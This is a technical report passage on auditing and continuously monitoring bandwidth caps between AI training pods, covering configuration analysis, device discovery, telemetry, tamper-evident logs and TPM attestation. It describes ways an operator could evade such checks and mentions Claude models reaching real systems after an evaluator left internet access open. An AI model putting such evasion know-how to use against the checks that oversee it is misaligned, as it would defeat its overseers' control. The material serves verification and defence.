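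Lucid Computing published the design without having built or tested it. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to install a traffic shaper and random routing on two servers with eight H100s each. The host, a government-funded research institute, will plan attacks on this setup without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad. The paper lists targets, including detection of traffic above the approved limit, but no results. Tests on two servers can show whether the shaper and router resist attack, but they can't show much about the full design, which assumes at least 100 pods behind each router.

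### Outbound limits against theft of model weights

AI companies already use a related limit to make their models harder to steal. A large model's parameters, also called weights, take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so an intruder needs either a fast connection or a long time to copy them. In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying the weights, security systems can block the traffic. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to copy the weights before being caught.

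Anthropic reported that setting the limits required its staff to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved their ability to detect attacks. This side benefit would also matter to an operator with pods.

The limits are still in use. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable protections for model weights. They remained on the list in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the next report on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten protections without saying which six. Later that month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its computing clusters now blocked all outbound traffic by default. An administrator therefore has to approve each exception, and any path administrators overlook stays closed. The same document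 describes a failure without such a default, in which Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests because internet access had mistakenly been left open in an outside evaluator's environment.

Anthropic's announcements give no rates, so they don't show whether a cap near 1 Mb/s would be workable. The limits also cover much more than a single pod. Scher and Thiergart expect a limit on outbound traffic meant to prevent theft to apply to an entire data center, which has to send answers to all its users. A cap on each pod could be far lower.

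A delay hinders training more than theft. A thief can wait ten hours for a copy because one copy is enough, but a training run would face the delay at every exchange. Compression also helps the thief more. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a stolen model could be compressed to about one bit per parameter and repaired afterward with more training. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would cut the transfer time at 1 Mb/s from 75 days to less than five. Someone training across pods would have to repair the damage throughout the run, which would use up much of the time saved.

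The precedent shows that a company can run outbound limits on production systems for more than a year. It is much weaker evidence that such limits would constrain the company itself, because Anthropic wants its limits to work and excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the threats it claims to stop. Even against the threats they are meant to stop, the limits depend on whoever administers the machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the company had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, including those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds also serve its models.

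## How an auditor reads the settings

Port speeds, VLANs, access lists and rate limiters are all settings, so an auditor can check them by reading them. One audit has five steps:

1. The operator declares every device and link in the cluster.
2. The auditor collects the running configuration of each device.
3. Software converts the different makers' formats into one model.
4. The auditor writes the agreed limits as rules that software can test.
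5. Software computes whether the settings permit any path that breaks a rule.

Suppose the cluster has four pods, A to D, each a rack of 72 GPUs in 18 servers. Every GPU has a 400 Gb/s Ethernet port connected to its pod's leaf switch. Each leaf switch has one 400 Gb/s link to each of two spine switches, which join the pods. A gateway attached to both spine switches carries users' traffic and loads models. Under the agreement, a pod may exchange up to 1 Mb/s with the gateway in each direction, but no traffic with other pods. The operator declares six switches, one gateway, 72 servers and 298 links.

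### Collecting the settings

The auditor has to collect the settings from the devices themselves, because a file the operator prepared earlier may not match the running configuration. The simplest method is a command-line export. An administrator logs in to a switch, types a command such as "show running-config" and saves the text while the auditor watches. The text normally includes every access list and rate limiter, but many switches omit settings left at their defaults. On switches that run Linux, the export may also omit changes made with ordinary Linux commands.

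Nearly every network device supports SNMP, the Simple Network Management Protocol, which dates from the 1980s. The auditor's software uses SNMP to request individual values, such as a port's actual speed or the addresses of the machines connected to it. SNMP is much less useful for checking access lists and rate limiters, because many manufacturers make those settings available through it only partly or not at all.

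The NETCONF protocol returns a device's configuration as structured data, which software can read more reliably than text written for people. On devices that keep separate running and saved configurations, the auditor can fetch both and check whether a restart would change the limits.

gNMI is newer still. Auditors would normally use it with OpenConfig, a set of data models that network operators wrote to describe switches from different makers in the same way. OpenConfig puts the value an administrator set next to the value in use, so a port set to "auto" also shows its actual speed. But makers support only parts of OpenConfig, and they describe many special features in formats of their own.

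All four methods work best on Ethernet switches. An AI cluster also has settings in places that a switch export doesn't cover:

| Settings | Where the auditor finds them |
|---|---|
| NIC firmware | The card maker's utility, run on each server |
| DPU rules | The DPU's own operating system, including forwarding rules that control software adds while the DPU is running |
| InfiniBand partitions | The subnet manager's records, compared with the copies in cards and switches |
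| Scale-up partitions | The control software for the scale-up switches, compared with the partition each GPU reports |

The four-pod cluster has six switches and 72 servers, each with several network cards, so most of the work of collecting settings is on the servers.

### One model and a set of rules

Nobody could check a large network by reading its configuration files line by line. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes a data center with 2,735 network devices and 8.7 million lines of configuration. Batfish is free software that engineers at many large companies use to find mistakes in such files. It translates each manufacturer's format into a common description of ports, VLANs, routes and access lists, so later steps don't depend on who made the switch. Batfish covers Ethernet equipment, firewalls and cloud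 networks. For an InfiniBand or NVLink network, the auditor would have to write a similar translator.

The auditor then turns the agreement into precise rules. This is harder than it sounds. As Brown and colleagues point out, "set A of hosts should reach set B" can mean that every machine in A must reach every machine in B, or that one machine in A must reach one in B, or something in between. For the four-pod cluster, suitable rules would be:

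- No packet from any server in one pod may reach any server in another pod, whatever addresses the packet carries.
- Every server must be able to reach the gateway.
- Every active port must appear in the declaration.
- All traffic between a pod and the spines must pass through a limiter, and the limits for each pod must add up to no more than 1 Mb/s in each direction, with a stated burst size.

The rule about reaching the gateway helps the auditor catch a broken network model. If the software failed to read the files, its model might show that no packet can go anywhere, and the cluster would pass every isolation test.

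The figure in the last rule is negotiable. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the auditor start with a default of 1 to 10 Mb/s and agree to more only if the operator can show that its services need it.

### Proving what can reach what

A connection test tries one kind of packet at a time. An ordinary packet's addresses, port numbers and protocol take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10^31 combinations, too many for an auditor to try. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) solved this problem by following whole sets of packets through the network at once.

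They write a set of packet headers as a row of 0s, 1s and x's, where x stands for either value. Suppose a header had only four bits, two for the source pod and two for the destination, with A as 00, B as 01, C as 10 and D as 11. A packet from A to B would be 0001, and xx01 would be every packet addressed to B. Each switch becomes a function T, which takes a set of headers h arriving at port p and gives the headers that come out and the ports they leave by:

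T(h, p) → {(h₁, p₁), (h₂, p₂), ...}

Another function carries packets across each cable to the port at the other end. The software starts at pod A's ports with xxxx, meaning every possible header, and applies the functions in turn along every path. If no headers are left at pod B, this proves that the settings let no packets through from pod A, as long as the model is accurate.

Now suppose a switch between the two pods has an access list that drops packets from A to B and permits everything else. The headers that still reach pod B are those addressed to B, minus the ones the list drops:

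xx01 − 0001 = 1x01 ∪ x101

The symbol ∪ combines the two sets, which together cover packets that leave pod A for pod B with the code for B, C or D in the source field. A server can put a false source address in its packets, so this access list doesn't isolate pod A if the operator wants to cheat. A connection test that uses true source addresses would not reveal the problem.

By default, Batfish wouldn't report this problem either. Brown and colleagues found that reports about false source addresses distract engineers, so the software considers only source addresses that the machines on a port are likely to use. An auditor has to override that default. A safer access list would ignore the source address and drop everything from the pod that isn't addressed to the gateway.

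Header space analysis needs each switch's forwarding table, the list that matches destinations to ports. Kazemian and colleagues collected these tables from working routers, along with the configuration files. Batfish can work from the configuration files alone. It simulates how the switches would exchange routes, computes the resulting forwarding tables, and follows sets of packets through them.

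A proof from configuration files assumes that each device follows its file. Caesar, Godfrey and King, who helped develop a tool called Anteater, preferred to analyze the forwarding tables because this catches software bugs that don't appear in the files. An auditor can use both methods and compare the tables that Batfish predicts with those the switches report. A difference means Batfish's model is wrong, the switch is faulty or someone has supplied the wrong file.

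### What the software has found in real networks

Kazemian and colleagues tested their software on Stanford University's backbone network, which had 26 routers and switches, over 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. On a laptop, the software took two and a half minutes to build a model of the network and then 13 seconds, on average, to test whether one part of the network could reach another. The software also found 12 paths on which packets could circle endlessly, caused by interactions between VLANs that people had set up by hand. A later version took about 40 milliseconds per reachability test, according to slides from the IETF, the main standards body for the internet.

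*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the paper that introduced Batfish, reports on two university networks whose operators knew of no faults. Batfish found 191 violations of its general consistency rules. The operators agreed that 119 were undesirable and fixed 33, leaving others because a repair would be complicated or might cause new problems. Several were kinds of fault that would matter for a pod boundary. Access lists for the same department differed between routers. Elsewhere, a filter's name was mistyped, and the router accepted everything because it had no filter by that name. This would have let one department divert other departments' traffic.

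The first version took four hours to compute the forwarding tables of the larger university network. The current version is about a thousand times faster at this step. Brown and colleagues ran it on 11 real networks with 75 to 2,735 devices. It took about five minutes on a laptop to analyze the largest and answer 100 reachability questions. A network for Meta's 83,000 GPUs would need roughly 6,500 switches with 64 ports each, if all three levels had full capacity. That is more than twice the size of the largest network tested, but even an hour of computing would be acceptable in an audit.

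Accuracy is a bigger concern. Brown and colleagues traced most of Batfish's errors to undocumented device behavior, such as how a router handles a reference to a list that doesn't exist. They now test unusual configurations on emulated devices and correct Batfish's model where it differs. This works well for engineers who make honest mistakes, but an operator who wanted to mislead an auditor could search for a combination of settings that the model gets wrong.

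The auditor can reduce this risk by insisting on simple configurations built from an agreed template and rejecting any feature the software doesn't model. Some of Batfish's users already simplify their networks to make them easier to check.

### Three faults in the four-pod cluster

Suppose the cluster has three faults that the operator hasn't mentioned:

- **An undeclared port.** Port 73 on pod A's leaf switch is active but missing from the declaration. Nobody assigned it to a VLAN, so it is in VLAN 1, the default. The switch still has an address in VLAN 1 from its installation and can therefore route packets between port 73 and the rest of pod A. A cable runs from the port to a spare network card in a pod B server.
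- **An access list that works in one direction.** Each spine should check the packets arriving from every leaf switch and drop those not addressed to the gateway. On spine 2, an administrator forgot to apply the list to the port from pod B. The spine blocks traffic going to pod B but not traffic coming from it.
- **A limiter that misses RDMA.** The operator limits outgoing traffic in the Linux settings of each server, at 55 kb/s. The 18 servers in a pod add up to 990 kb/s, just under the cap.

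The software finds the access list fault easily. The four pods form 12 pairs of sender and receiver, and each pair has a path through either spine, so the settings have to close 24 paths. The analysis shows that 21 are closed and that pod B can send to the three other pods through spine 2. The software can also produce an example packet and list the rules that applied to it along its path.

A connection test would probably miss this. Pod B's leaf switch spreads connections across both spines, so the test might go through spine 1, which blocks it. Even if the test packet went through spine 2 and reached pod A, the spines would drop the reply. Batfish also has a check for packets that get through on one path but not another, which would flag spine 2 even if the auditor had written no rule about pods.

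The undeclared port is only partly visible. If the software is programmed to treat unassigned ports on this model as members of VLAN 1, it will show that whatever is connected to port 73 can exchange data with pod A at 400 Gb/s without passing through a spine. The port also breaks the rule that every active port must appear in the declaration. But a switch's configuration doesn't record what is at the other end of a cable, so the report would show an unexplained connection to pod A and none to pod B. If the cable ran directly from a spare card in pod A to a spare card in pod B, the switch files wouldn't show it at all.

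The analysis misses the limiter fault. Kazemian and colleagues left bandwidth out of their model because it has no effect on where packets go. According to lecture slides from FM India (2022), Minesweeper, another network verifier, has the same gap because it doesn't support rules about quantities. Adding up the limits wouldn't reveal the fault either, because the total is correct. RDMA traffic escapes the limits because it bypasses Linux, and no configuration file records that.

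The auditor has to know that RDMA traffic bypasses the server's operating system, and add a rule that the limiter must be outside it, for example on the leaf switch. Batfish can then check that all traffic leaving the pod passes through the device with the limiter. If that limiter applied only to TCP, the auditor could treat its matching conditions as an access list and search for packets that leave the pod without matching. The results would include RDMA packets, which use UDP on Ethernet. A live bandwidth test would expose both a limiter inside the operating system and one that applies only to TCP.

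The faults are much worse in combination. Some RDMA modes need no reply, so pod B could send data to pod A through spine 2 at up to 400 Gb/s, which is 400,000 times the cap, even though every server's settings showed a limit of 55 kb/s.

### Devices missing from the list

The hardest part of the audit is confirming that the device list is complete. A perfect analysis of six switches gives no information about a seventh that the operator didn't declare. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for AI verification in general, between checking that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. In the simplest version of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's protocol, the auditor has only the operator's word that the monitoring covers every link.

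The four-pod declaration is incomplete. If each server has four GPU ports and one port each for storage, front-end traffic and management, the cluster has 504 server ports, and only 288 of them connect to the declared leaf switches. The other 216 must connect to other switches, which belong in the audit too.

An auditor does better to start from the accelerators than from the operator's network diagram. The auditor lists every network port in every server, finds out where each active port leads, adds any new device to the list, and repeats the process for that device's ports. The search ends when every active port leads to a listed device or to an agreed exit from the cluster. Virtual devices count too, since a server can run a software switch that forwards traffic like a physical one. According to *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, new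 rules for the US power grid require companies to identify and track such virtual systems and the hardware they share.

The auditor can quickly trace these links using neighbor discovery. With the most common protocol, LLDP, a device regularly sends a short message out of each port, containing the names of the device and the port. The device at the other end stores the message and doesn't pass it on. If the auditor collects these records from every switch, each declared link should appear twice, once from each end. A link that appears only once, or a name that isn't on the list, needs an explanation. In the four-pod cluster, the record for port 73 might name the server in pod B.

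LLDP shows only what the neighboring device announces, though. An administrator can turn it off or have a device announce a false name, and many servers don't send LLDP messages at all.

Address tables are harder to avoid. Every network card has a hardware address, and an Ethernet switch records the port where it last saw each address so that it can send replies there. A device that doesn't announce itself through LLDP still appears in this table when it sends ordinary traffic. The first half of the address usually identifies the card's maker. If the table lists 20 addresses on a port that should lead to one server, there may be an undeclared switch behind the port, or the server may be running virtual machines.

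These tables can also be incomplete or misleading. Switches typically forget an address after a few minutes without traffic, so an auditor who collects the table only once will miss a device that is quiet at the time. Software can also change a network card's address, so a hidden device could copy the address of a declared one.

Kazemian and colleagues left learned addresses out of their reachability model because these addresses can hide faults that appear only when the entries expire. An auditor should also leave them out of the reachability proof, but use them to check the device list.

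Neither method can find a network that never touches a declared device. If the operator ran separate cables between spare cards in the servers, the auditor would have to notice the cards in the servers' hardware records or see the cables during an inspection. Accelerators in an undeclared building would not appear in any of these records. For those, Baker and colleagues turn to other evidence, including whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

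### How payment companies and power grids do it

Audits of network settings are routine in other industries. Businesses that handle card payments follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Many of them separate the systems that hold card data from the rest of their network, which is similar to a pod boundary. The standard requires an accurate diagram of every connection to those systems, approval for each change to a boundary device, and configuration files that match the active settings. The Council still treated this version as current in June 2026, when it invited comments on it.

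The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the power grid. Its *CIP-010-5* covers changes to the settings of important control systems and, like the version it replaces, has a 35-day interval for checking changes. FERC (2026), the US energy regulator, approved it in March 2026 as part of a group of standards that take effect on July 1, 2028, according to *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* by Dragos, a company that secures industrial networks.

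| Standard | Check | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Review of boundary devices' configurations | 6 months |
| PCI DSS | Attempt to break through the segmentation | 12 months, or 6 for service providers, and after any change to it |
| NERC CIP-010-5 | Check for unauthorized changes on high-impact systems | 35 days |
| NERC CIP-010-5 | Vulnerability assessment, on paper or by active testing | 15 months |
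| NERC CIP-010-5 | Active vulnerability test of high-impact systems | 36 months |

The 12-month interval is from a copy of the rule on the website WithPCI. June 2025 guidance from the PCI Security Standards Council adds that service providers' tests must cover every segmentation method in use. The tester may be an employee who is qualified and organizationally independent.

Payment companies and electric utilities do most of this checking themselves and keep records for an outside assessor. NERC requires utilities to keep the evidence for three years. Self-checking makes sense for these companies because they suffer if an attacker gets in. An AI operator that wanted to break a bandwidth limit would have the opposite incentive, and could remove the limit the day after a review and restore it before the next one.

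The procedures are still useful models. A record of approved changes lets an auditor ask about any difference between two visits, and the required test after every change would reveal a limiter that an administrator had moved to the wrong place. The payment rules are also strict about separation. The PCI Security Standards Council counts a system as outside the protected zone only if it couldn't affect the zone's security even after an attacker had taken it over. An auditor of pods should similarly assume that the servers run hostile software, including software that sends false addresses.

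### What the files reveal

Configuration files are sensitive, even though auditing them doesn't expose the operator's models or its users' conversations. The number and speed of the ports show how much computing power the operator has and how it is arranged. Administrators often label ports with the names of customers or projects. Routes and addresses can reveal links to other sites and suppliers, and some files contain weakly protected passwords. The access lists would also help someone trying to steal model weights, because they show which connections out of the cluster are allowed.

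Network operators guard this information even from researchers. The two universities in the first Batfish study asked for anonymity, and Kazemian and colleagues withheld Stanford's exact addresses and ports. Brown and colleagues ran some of their tests on a different computer because confidentiality rules prevented them from copying certain networks' data.

The operator can remove passwords and labels from the files before handing them over, without affecting the analysis. Addresses are harder to hide because access lists refer to them. Each address needs the same substitute in every file, and addresses in the same range must still share a range after the substitution. Editing the files also gives the operator a chance to change the limits, so the auditor should choose some switches at random and compare their edited files with the originals on site.

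The files can also stay in the operator's building. The auditor brings the software, both parties examine the computer that will run it, and the auditor leaves with only a list of broken rules. The auditor and operator have to agree in advance how much detail the list may contain, because Batfish normally prints the routes and access rules behind each violation. The computer can be modest, since Brown and colleagues needed only a laptop for their network of 2,735 devices.

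## Checking the settings continuously

An audit of configuration files shows the settings at only one moment, and even a very short lapse in a limit between audits lets a lot of data through.

### What a lapse is worth

Without limits, a pod of 128 accelerators, each with a 400 Gb/s scale-out port, can send out a combined 51.2 Tb/s (6.4 TB/s). Under a cap of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s), the pod would need about 1.6 years to send what it could send in one second without the cap. The 810 GB of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B would ideally take 0.13 seconds to send without the cap and 75 days with it.

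Many real pods would need longer. In the four-pod cluster, only two 400 Gb/s links lead from each pod to the spines, so the same transfer would take at least eight seconds. But low-communication training needs few exchanges. If the pods train for 500 steps of 6.2 seconds between exchanges, the operator has to lift the cap only once every 52 minutes.

Suppose a script lifts the cap for ten seconds during each exchange. The cap is then in place 99.7% of the time, so an auditor who reads the settings at a random moment has about one chance in 310 of finding it missing. The auditor would need about 700 readings, or a month of hourly readings, for a 90% chance of catching one lapse. If the operator can predict when the readings will happen, the auditor may never catch one. NERC's 35-day interval for checking changes to power grid systems would leave time for almost 1,000 exchanges. A reading that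 finds the cap in place is therefore weak evidence that it stays in place between readings.

The auditor doesn't have to notice a lapse within seconds, though. With 128 such pods, training Llama would take about 70 days and 1,900 exchanges. An auditor who discovered the lapses within a day would know about the run before it was 2% complete. A day's delay matters more when a violation takes only one transfer, such as copying a forbidden model into a pod.

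### What each method can detect

| Method | What it detects | Typical delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled polling | The settings at the moment of reading | Up to one interval | Changes reversed between readings |
| Change notices | Each change to a supported setting | Seconds | Unsupported settings |
| Configuration hashes | Any difference from the agreed file | Up to one interval | Changes reversed between readings; settings outside the file |
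| Command logs | Who entered which command | Seconds | Changes made with other tools |
| Byte counters | Data that passed through a port, whatever its settings | Up to one interval | Ports that nobody reads |

In polling, the auditor's software requests the settings at intervals. With one reading a minute at unpredictable moments, the 700 readings in the example would take 12 hours instead of a month. *Subscription to YANG Notifications for Datastore Updates* (Clemm and Voit, 2019) lists several drawbacks of polling. Requests often get lost when the network is under stress, which is when the data matters most. Slight variations in the intervals make readings hard to compare, and frequent requests burden the network even if nothing has changed.

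Clemm and Voit's standard lets a collector subscribe to chosen settings instead, and the device sends a notice when one of them changes. To limit the number of messages, the subscription can include a dampening period, which is a minimum wait between notices. Suppose an administrator raises a limit from 1 Mb/s to 400 Gb/s and restores it during this wait. The device still has to send a notice, but it gives only the final value of 1 Mb/s, so the auditor learns that something happened but not how high the limit went. Since the settings at a pod boundary should rarely change, the auditor can ask for no dampening period.

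OpenConfig's *gRPC Network Management Interface (gNMI)* defines similar notices. A device first sends the current value of every chosen setting and then only the changes. The auditor can request a heartbeat, which makes the device resend each value at a fixed interval even if it hasn't changed. Without heartbeats, a long silence could mean either that the settings haven't changed or that the notices have stopped arriving. Messages may arrive out of order, so the auditor has to sort them by timestamp before reconstructing what happened.

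Manufacturers support different parts of these protocols:

- NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches can send notices of changes, or samples as often as once a second. They report port speeds and byte counts, but the manual's list of available values doesn't include partition keys, so the auditor still needs the subnet manager's records.
- NVIDIA's *gNMI Streaming*, from the manual for its Ethernet switches, includes each rule of an access list and the number of bytes that have matched it.
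- Nokia's routers send notices for all changes to the configuration, but only for some of the values that describe a device's current state. They accept a subscription to a whole group of values and then send notices only for the supported ones.
- Juniper's *Configuring gNMI Heartbeat Interval for ON_CHANGE Subscriptions* describes heartbeats for sensor data. However, Juniper's *gNMI Subscription* lists a heartbeat option among the features that don't work for configuration settings.

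On Juniper's devices, an administrator can also mark a line of the configuration as inactive, so that it stays in the file but has no effect. According to Juniper, gNMI messages don't validly report this kind of change. An auditor who relied on them could believe that a rate limiter was still working after an administrator had switched it off. Before relying on change notices, the auditor should have the operator change each kind of boundary setting once, and should check that the right notice arrives each time.

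Configuration hashes are useful when the operator wants to keep its files private. The auditor stores the hash of an approved file, and software compares it with a fresh hash of the running configuration. Even a new timestamp or a reordered list changes the hash, so the software has to put the file into a standard form before hashing it. A mismatch doesn't show what changed, so the auditor needs to see the two files, or at least the lines that differ, to find out whether the change matters.

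Command logs record the administrator's name, the time and the exact command, and many switches can send each entry to an outside server immediately. These logs are the best record for finding out who lifted a limit and why. But administrators can often change the same settings through control software, a programming interface or the switch's underlying Linux system, and a log of typed commands may miss all of these changes. On InfiniBand, the auditor also needs the subnet manager's logs.

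### Why byte counters matter most

A cumulative counter records the total bytes that have passed through a port, so it shows excess traffic however briefly a limit was missing and whichever setting someone changed. At 1 Mb/s, a pod may send 450 MB an hour. A single 810 GB exchange is 1,800 times that amount, and the counter still shows the excess an hour later.

Compression reduces the excess, but the counter would still show it. With the compression used in the Covenant-72B run, an update for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 11 GB, which is 25 times the hourly allowance. To stay within the allowance, the operator would have to spread the update over 25 hours, the same time it would take with the cap in place.

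Sarbakysh and Moskvin also found alarms based on total volume much more reliable than alarms based on speed, which gave noisy readings. Sampling speed every millisecond instead of every 15 seconds would help, but building such a monitor and synchronizing its readings across machines would be a separate project. A cumulative counter of total volume doesn't need that precision.

Auditors can misread traffic counters. Many older network tools use 32-bit byte counters, which return to zero after about 4.3 GB. A 400 Gb/s port can send that much in 0.09 seconds, so a large transfer could appear as a small one. A 64-bit counter would take over ten years to return to zero at the same speed. InfiniBand's standard data counters count in units of four bytes, so an auditor who reads them as bytes will underestimate the traffic fourfold.

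Counters also return to zero when a switch restarts, and on many devices an administrator can clear them. The auditor can compare the two ends of the link, since the bytes leaving the pod's switch should match those arriving at the next one. For port-speed caps, the auditor can also check NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, which count intentional and unintentional link interruptions separately. Changing a port's speed interrupts its link, so the auditor should ask about any unexplained intentional interruption, even if the speed is now correct.

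The auditor still has to watch the settings. A change notice can arrive before any data has moved, and it points to the cause. Counters also can't show traffic that leaves through a port that isn't on the device list.

### Records that are hard to alter afterward

An operator who broke a limit might later try to delete the evidence. A switch can make deletions detectable by numbering its log records and signing each one with a secret key. If someone deletes record 57, which shows that an administrator lifted the limit, the log skips from 56 to 58. Nobody without the key can renumber record 58 to close the gap, because its signature would no longer match.

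A hash chain protects the whole sequence. For each new record, the switch computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The value h₅₇ depends on record 57 and every record before it, and all later values depend on h₅₇. If the operator alters, removes or reorders an old record, the final value changes. An auditor who has stored only that final value, typically 32 to 64 bytes, can detect the alteration by recomputing the chain.

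None of this protects the newest records, which the operator could delete before the auditor receives them. So the switch should send each record off-site immediately, and each heartbeat should include the latest record number and chain value. The receiving server should use an append-only log, which lets software add records but never change or remove them. Both the operator and the auditor can keep a copy, so neither can rewrite the history alone.

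The operator might also reset the numbering and start a new log. O'Gara and colleagues list monotonic counters, which can only increase, among the components that hardware-based verification could use. A protected counter would prevent a switch from issuing the same record number twice. These protections apply only after a device has made a record, so an administrator with enough control over the device may still be able to falsify what it records.

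### How to treat missing data

Telemetry sometimes stops for innocent reasons. NVIDIA's Ethernet switches can open the connection to an outside collector themselves, and after a failure they retry every 30 seconds by default. Changing a security certificate disconnects these sessions. The InfiniBand switches accept at most ten telemetry connections at once, so the operator's own monitoring tools could use all ten and keep the auditor's from connecting. NVIDIA's *Open Telemetry Export* describes a second way to send counters from its Ethernet switches, which would help if only the first connection had failed.

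Clemm and Voit's standard helps the auditor recognize gaps in the data. A device must tell its subscribers if it can't deliver complete updates, and if the connection breaks, the subscription ends or pauses instead of continuing with missing notices. The auditor still has to decide what might have happened during the gap.

Traffic counters can often show whether a large exchange took place while telemetry was down. In a three-hour gap, a pod under a 1 Mb/s cap is allowed to send up to 1.35 GB. The auditor compares the counter readings from before and after the gap. If the total has risen by less than 1.35 GB and the counter hasn't reset, no large exchange took place. If the switch restarted, the counter at the other end of the link may still hold the total.

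When neither end has a usable reading, the safest assumption is that the ports ran at full speed. For the pod of 128 accelerators, an hour at full speed is 23 PB. This assumption is harsh on an operator whose equipment fails by accident, but a softer rule would make a failed collector the easiest way to hide an exchange. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. States could also presume that a refusal indicates a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Missing data could be treated the same way as a refusal once the operator has had a fixed time to explain and repair the fault.

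### What a network device can attest

Attestation separately checks whether the switch that sends the notices and counters started with genuine software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest hardware attestation as a stronger alternative to the operator's own assurance that its reports are accurate. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), published by the IETF as RFC 9683, explains how attestation works for switches and routers. It uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a protected chip that stores keys and measurements separately from the device's main processor.

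1. At the factory, the manufacturer sets up one key in the TPM to identify the device and another to sign reports. The private keys never leave the chip, and certificates link both to the device's serial number.
2. When the device starts, a small piece of trusted code computes a hash of the next piece of software before running it. That software measures the next piece in turn, until the operating system is running.
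3. The device writes each hash in a log and also passes it to the TPM, which combines it with the value in one of its registers: new value = H(old value ‖ new hash). Software can't set a register to a value of its choice.
4. The auditor sends the device a random number. The TPM returns a quote, a signed message that contains this number and the register values, and the device adds its log.
5. The auditor checks the signature. The random number shows that the quote is new, and recomputing the registers from the log shows whether anyone has altered the log.
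6. The auditor compares the hashes in the log with reference values, the hashes that approved software should produce. These usually come from the manufacturer, with its signature.

The first code the switch runs has to be trustworthy, because nothing measures it. Someone could also move a TPM from a genuine switch into a counterfeit one, which might then pass the same checks. Fedorkow and colleagues advise the owner to protect the device physically. But under a bandwidth limit, the auditor is checking the owner, so the auditor would need seals or inspections.

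A quote normally doesn't cover settings that someone changes after start-up. Fedorkow and colleagues aim to show that software and configuration were unmodified "when the device started", and leave continuous checks of a running system outside their scope. The manual for NVIDIA's InfiniBand switch software lists measurements of the firmware, the boot loaders and operating system kernel, and the policy on which software may start, but none of port speeds or other network settings. NVIDIA provides a command that produces a quote with the auditor's random number, but if an administrator raised every port from 10 to 400 Gb/s, the next quote would contain the same register values as before.

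NICs and DPUs have their own attestation. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 cards, the BlueField-3 DPU and a chip for NVLink switches. The ConnectX-8's measurements include hashes of its firmware, firmware configuration and hardware configuration. NVIDIA doesn't state whether the firmware configuration includes a speed or rate limit set by an administrator. It probably doesn't, because NVIDIA publishes the reference values with its firmware, and no published value could match every customer's choice. A DPU's forwarding rules can also change at any time after it starts.

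Attestation could cover temporary changes to network limits, much as one ConnectX-8 measurement does for debug tokens, which unlock special functions for support and testing. The measurement shows whether anyone has used a debug token since the card's last reset, even if the token is no longer active. A similar field for network limits would show that an administrator had raised a limit, even if they had since restored it.

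A TPM could do the same for a switch. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest that designers might record rare events such as configuration changes in a separate register from routine measurements. If the register starts at R, raising a limit changes it to H(R ‖ raise), and restoring the limit changes it to H(H(R ‖ raise) ‖ restore). The settings are then the same as before, but the register stays different until the device restarts. Quotes from TPM 2.0, the current version of the chip, include a count of restarts, so a restart would be visible too. The switch's software would have to report every change to the TPM, so this design depends on software that an administrator can't alter.

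With today's equipment, attestation works best alongside the other methods. A quote can show that the switch started with approved software, which makes its later notices and counters more credible. The auditor should request a new quote after every restart and update. Some operators may want to keep quotes confidential, because the software versions in them could help an attacker find known weaknesses.

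### False alarms and declared maintenance

Honest operators also change network settings when they replace broken switches, add servers or install updates. How often they do so depends on the network's size and growth rate, so an auditor would have to measure the normal rate during a trial period. If an operator changed the settings of each switch once a month, an auditor would receive around 220 change notices a day from a network of about 6,500 switches, enough for Meta's 83,000 GPUs. If one in 50 affected a pod boundary, four or five a day would need attention.

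Missing heartbeats could cause more work. At one heartbeat a minute, the same switches would send over nine million a day. If only one in 100,000 got lost, the auditor would see more than 90 gaps every day. The software should therefore close a case automatically if the counters show too little data passed to matter.

The operator can declare planned maintenance in advance. The declaration would name the devices, the settings that will change, the start and end times, and the amount of data the operator expects to transfer. Afterward, the auditor's software would check that the limits are back in place and compare the counters with the declared amount. The amount of data matters more than the length of the maintenance window. An hour without a limiter gives no advantage if the pod sends only 200 MB, but one second at full speed is enough for almost eight exchanges.

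| What the auditor sees | What the counters show | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A declared change | Traffic within the allowance | Maintenance; confirm that the limit is back |
| An undeclared change | Traffic within the allowance | Procedural fault; the operator explains and corrects it by a deadline |
| A declared model load | Incoming data matches the model's size | Permitted if outgoing data also stays within its limit |
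| Any other event, or none | Traffic above the allowance | Suspected violation; investigate immediately |
| Missing telemetry | No usable reading at either end | Treat as traffic above the allowance |

Emergency repairs can't wait for a declaration, so the operator could make the repair first and report it within an hour. The counters would show whether any unusual traffic had passed in the meantime. Frequent emergencies in the same pods would still justify an inspection, particularly if they came at the regular intervals that low-communication training needs.

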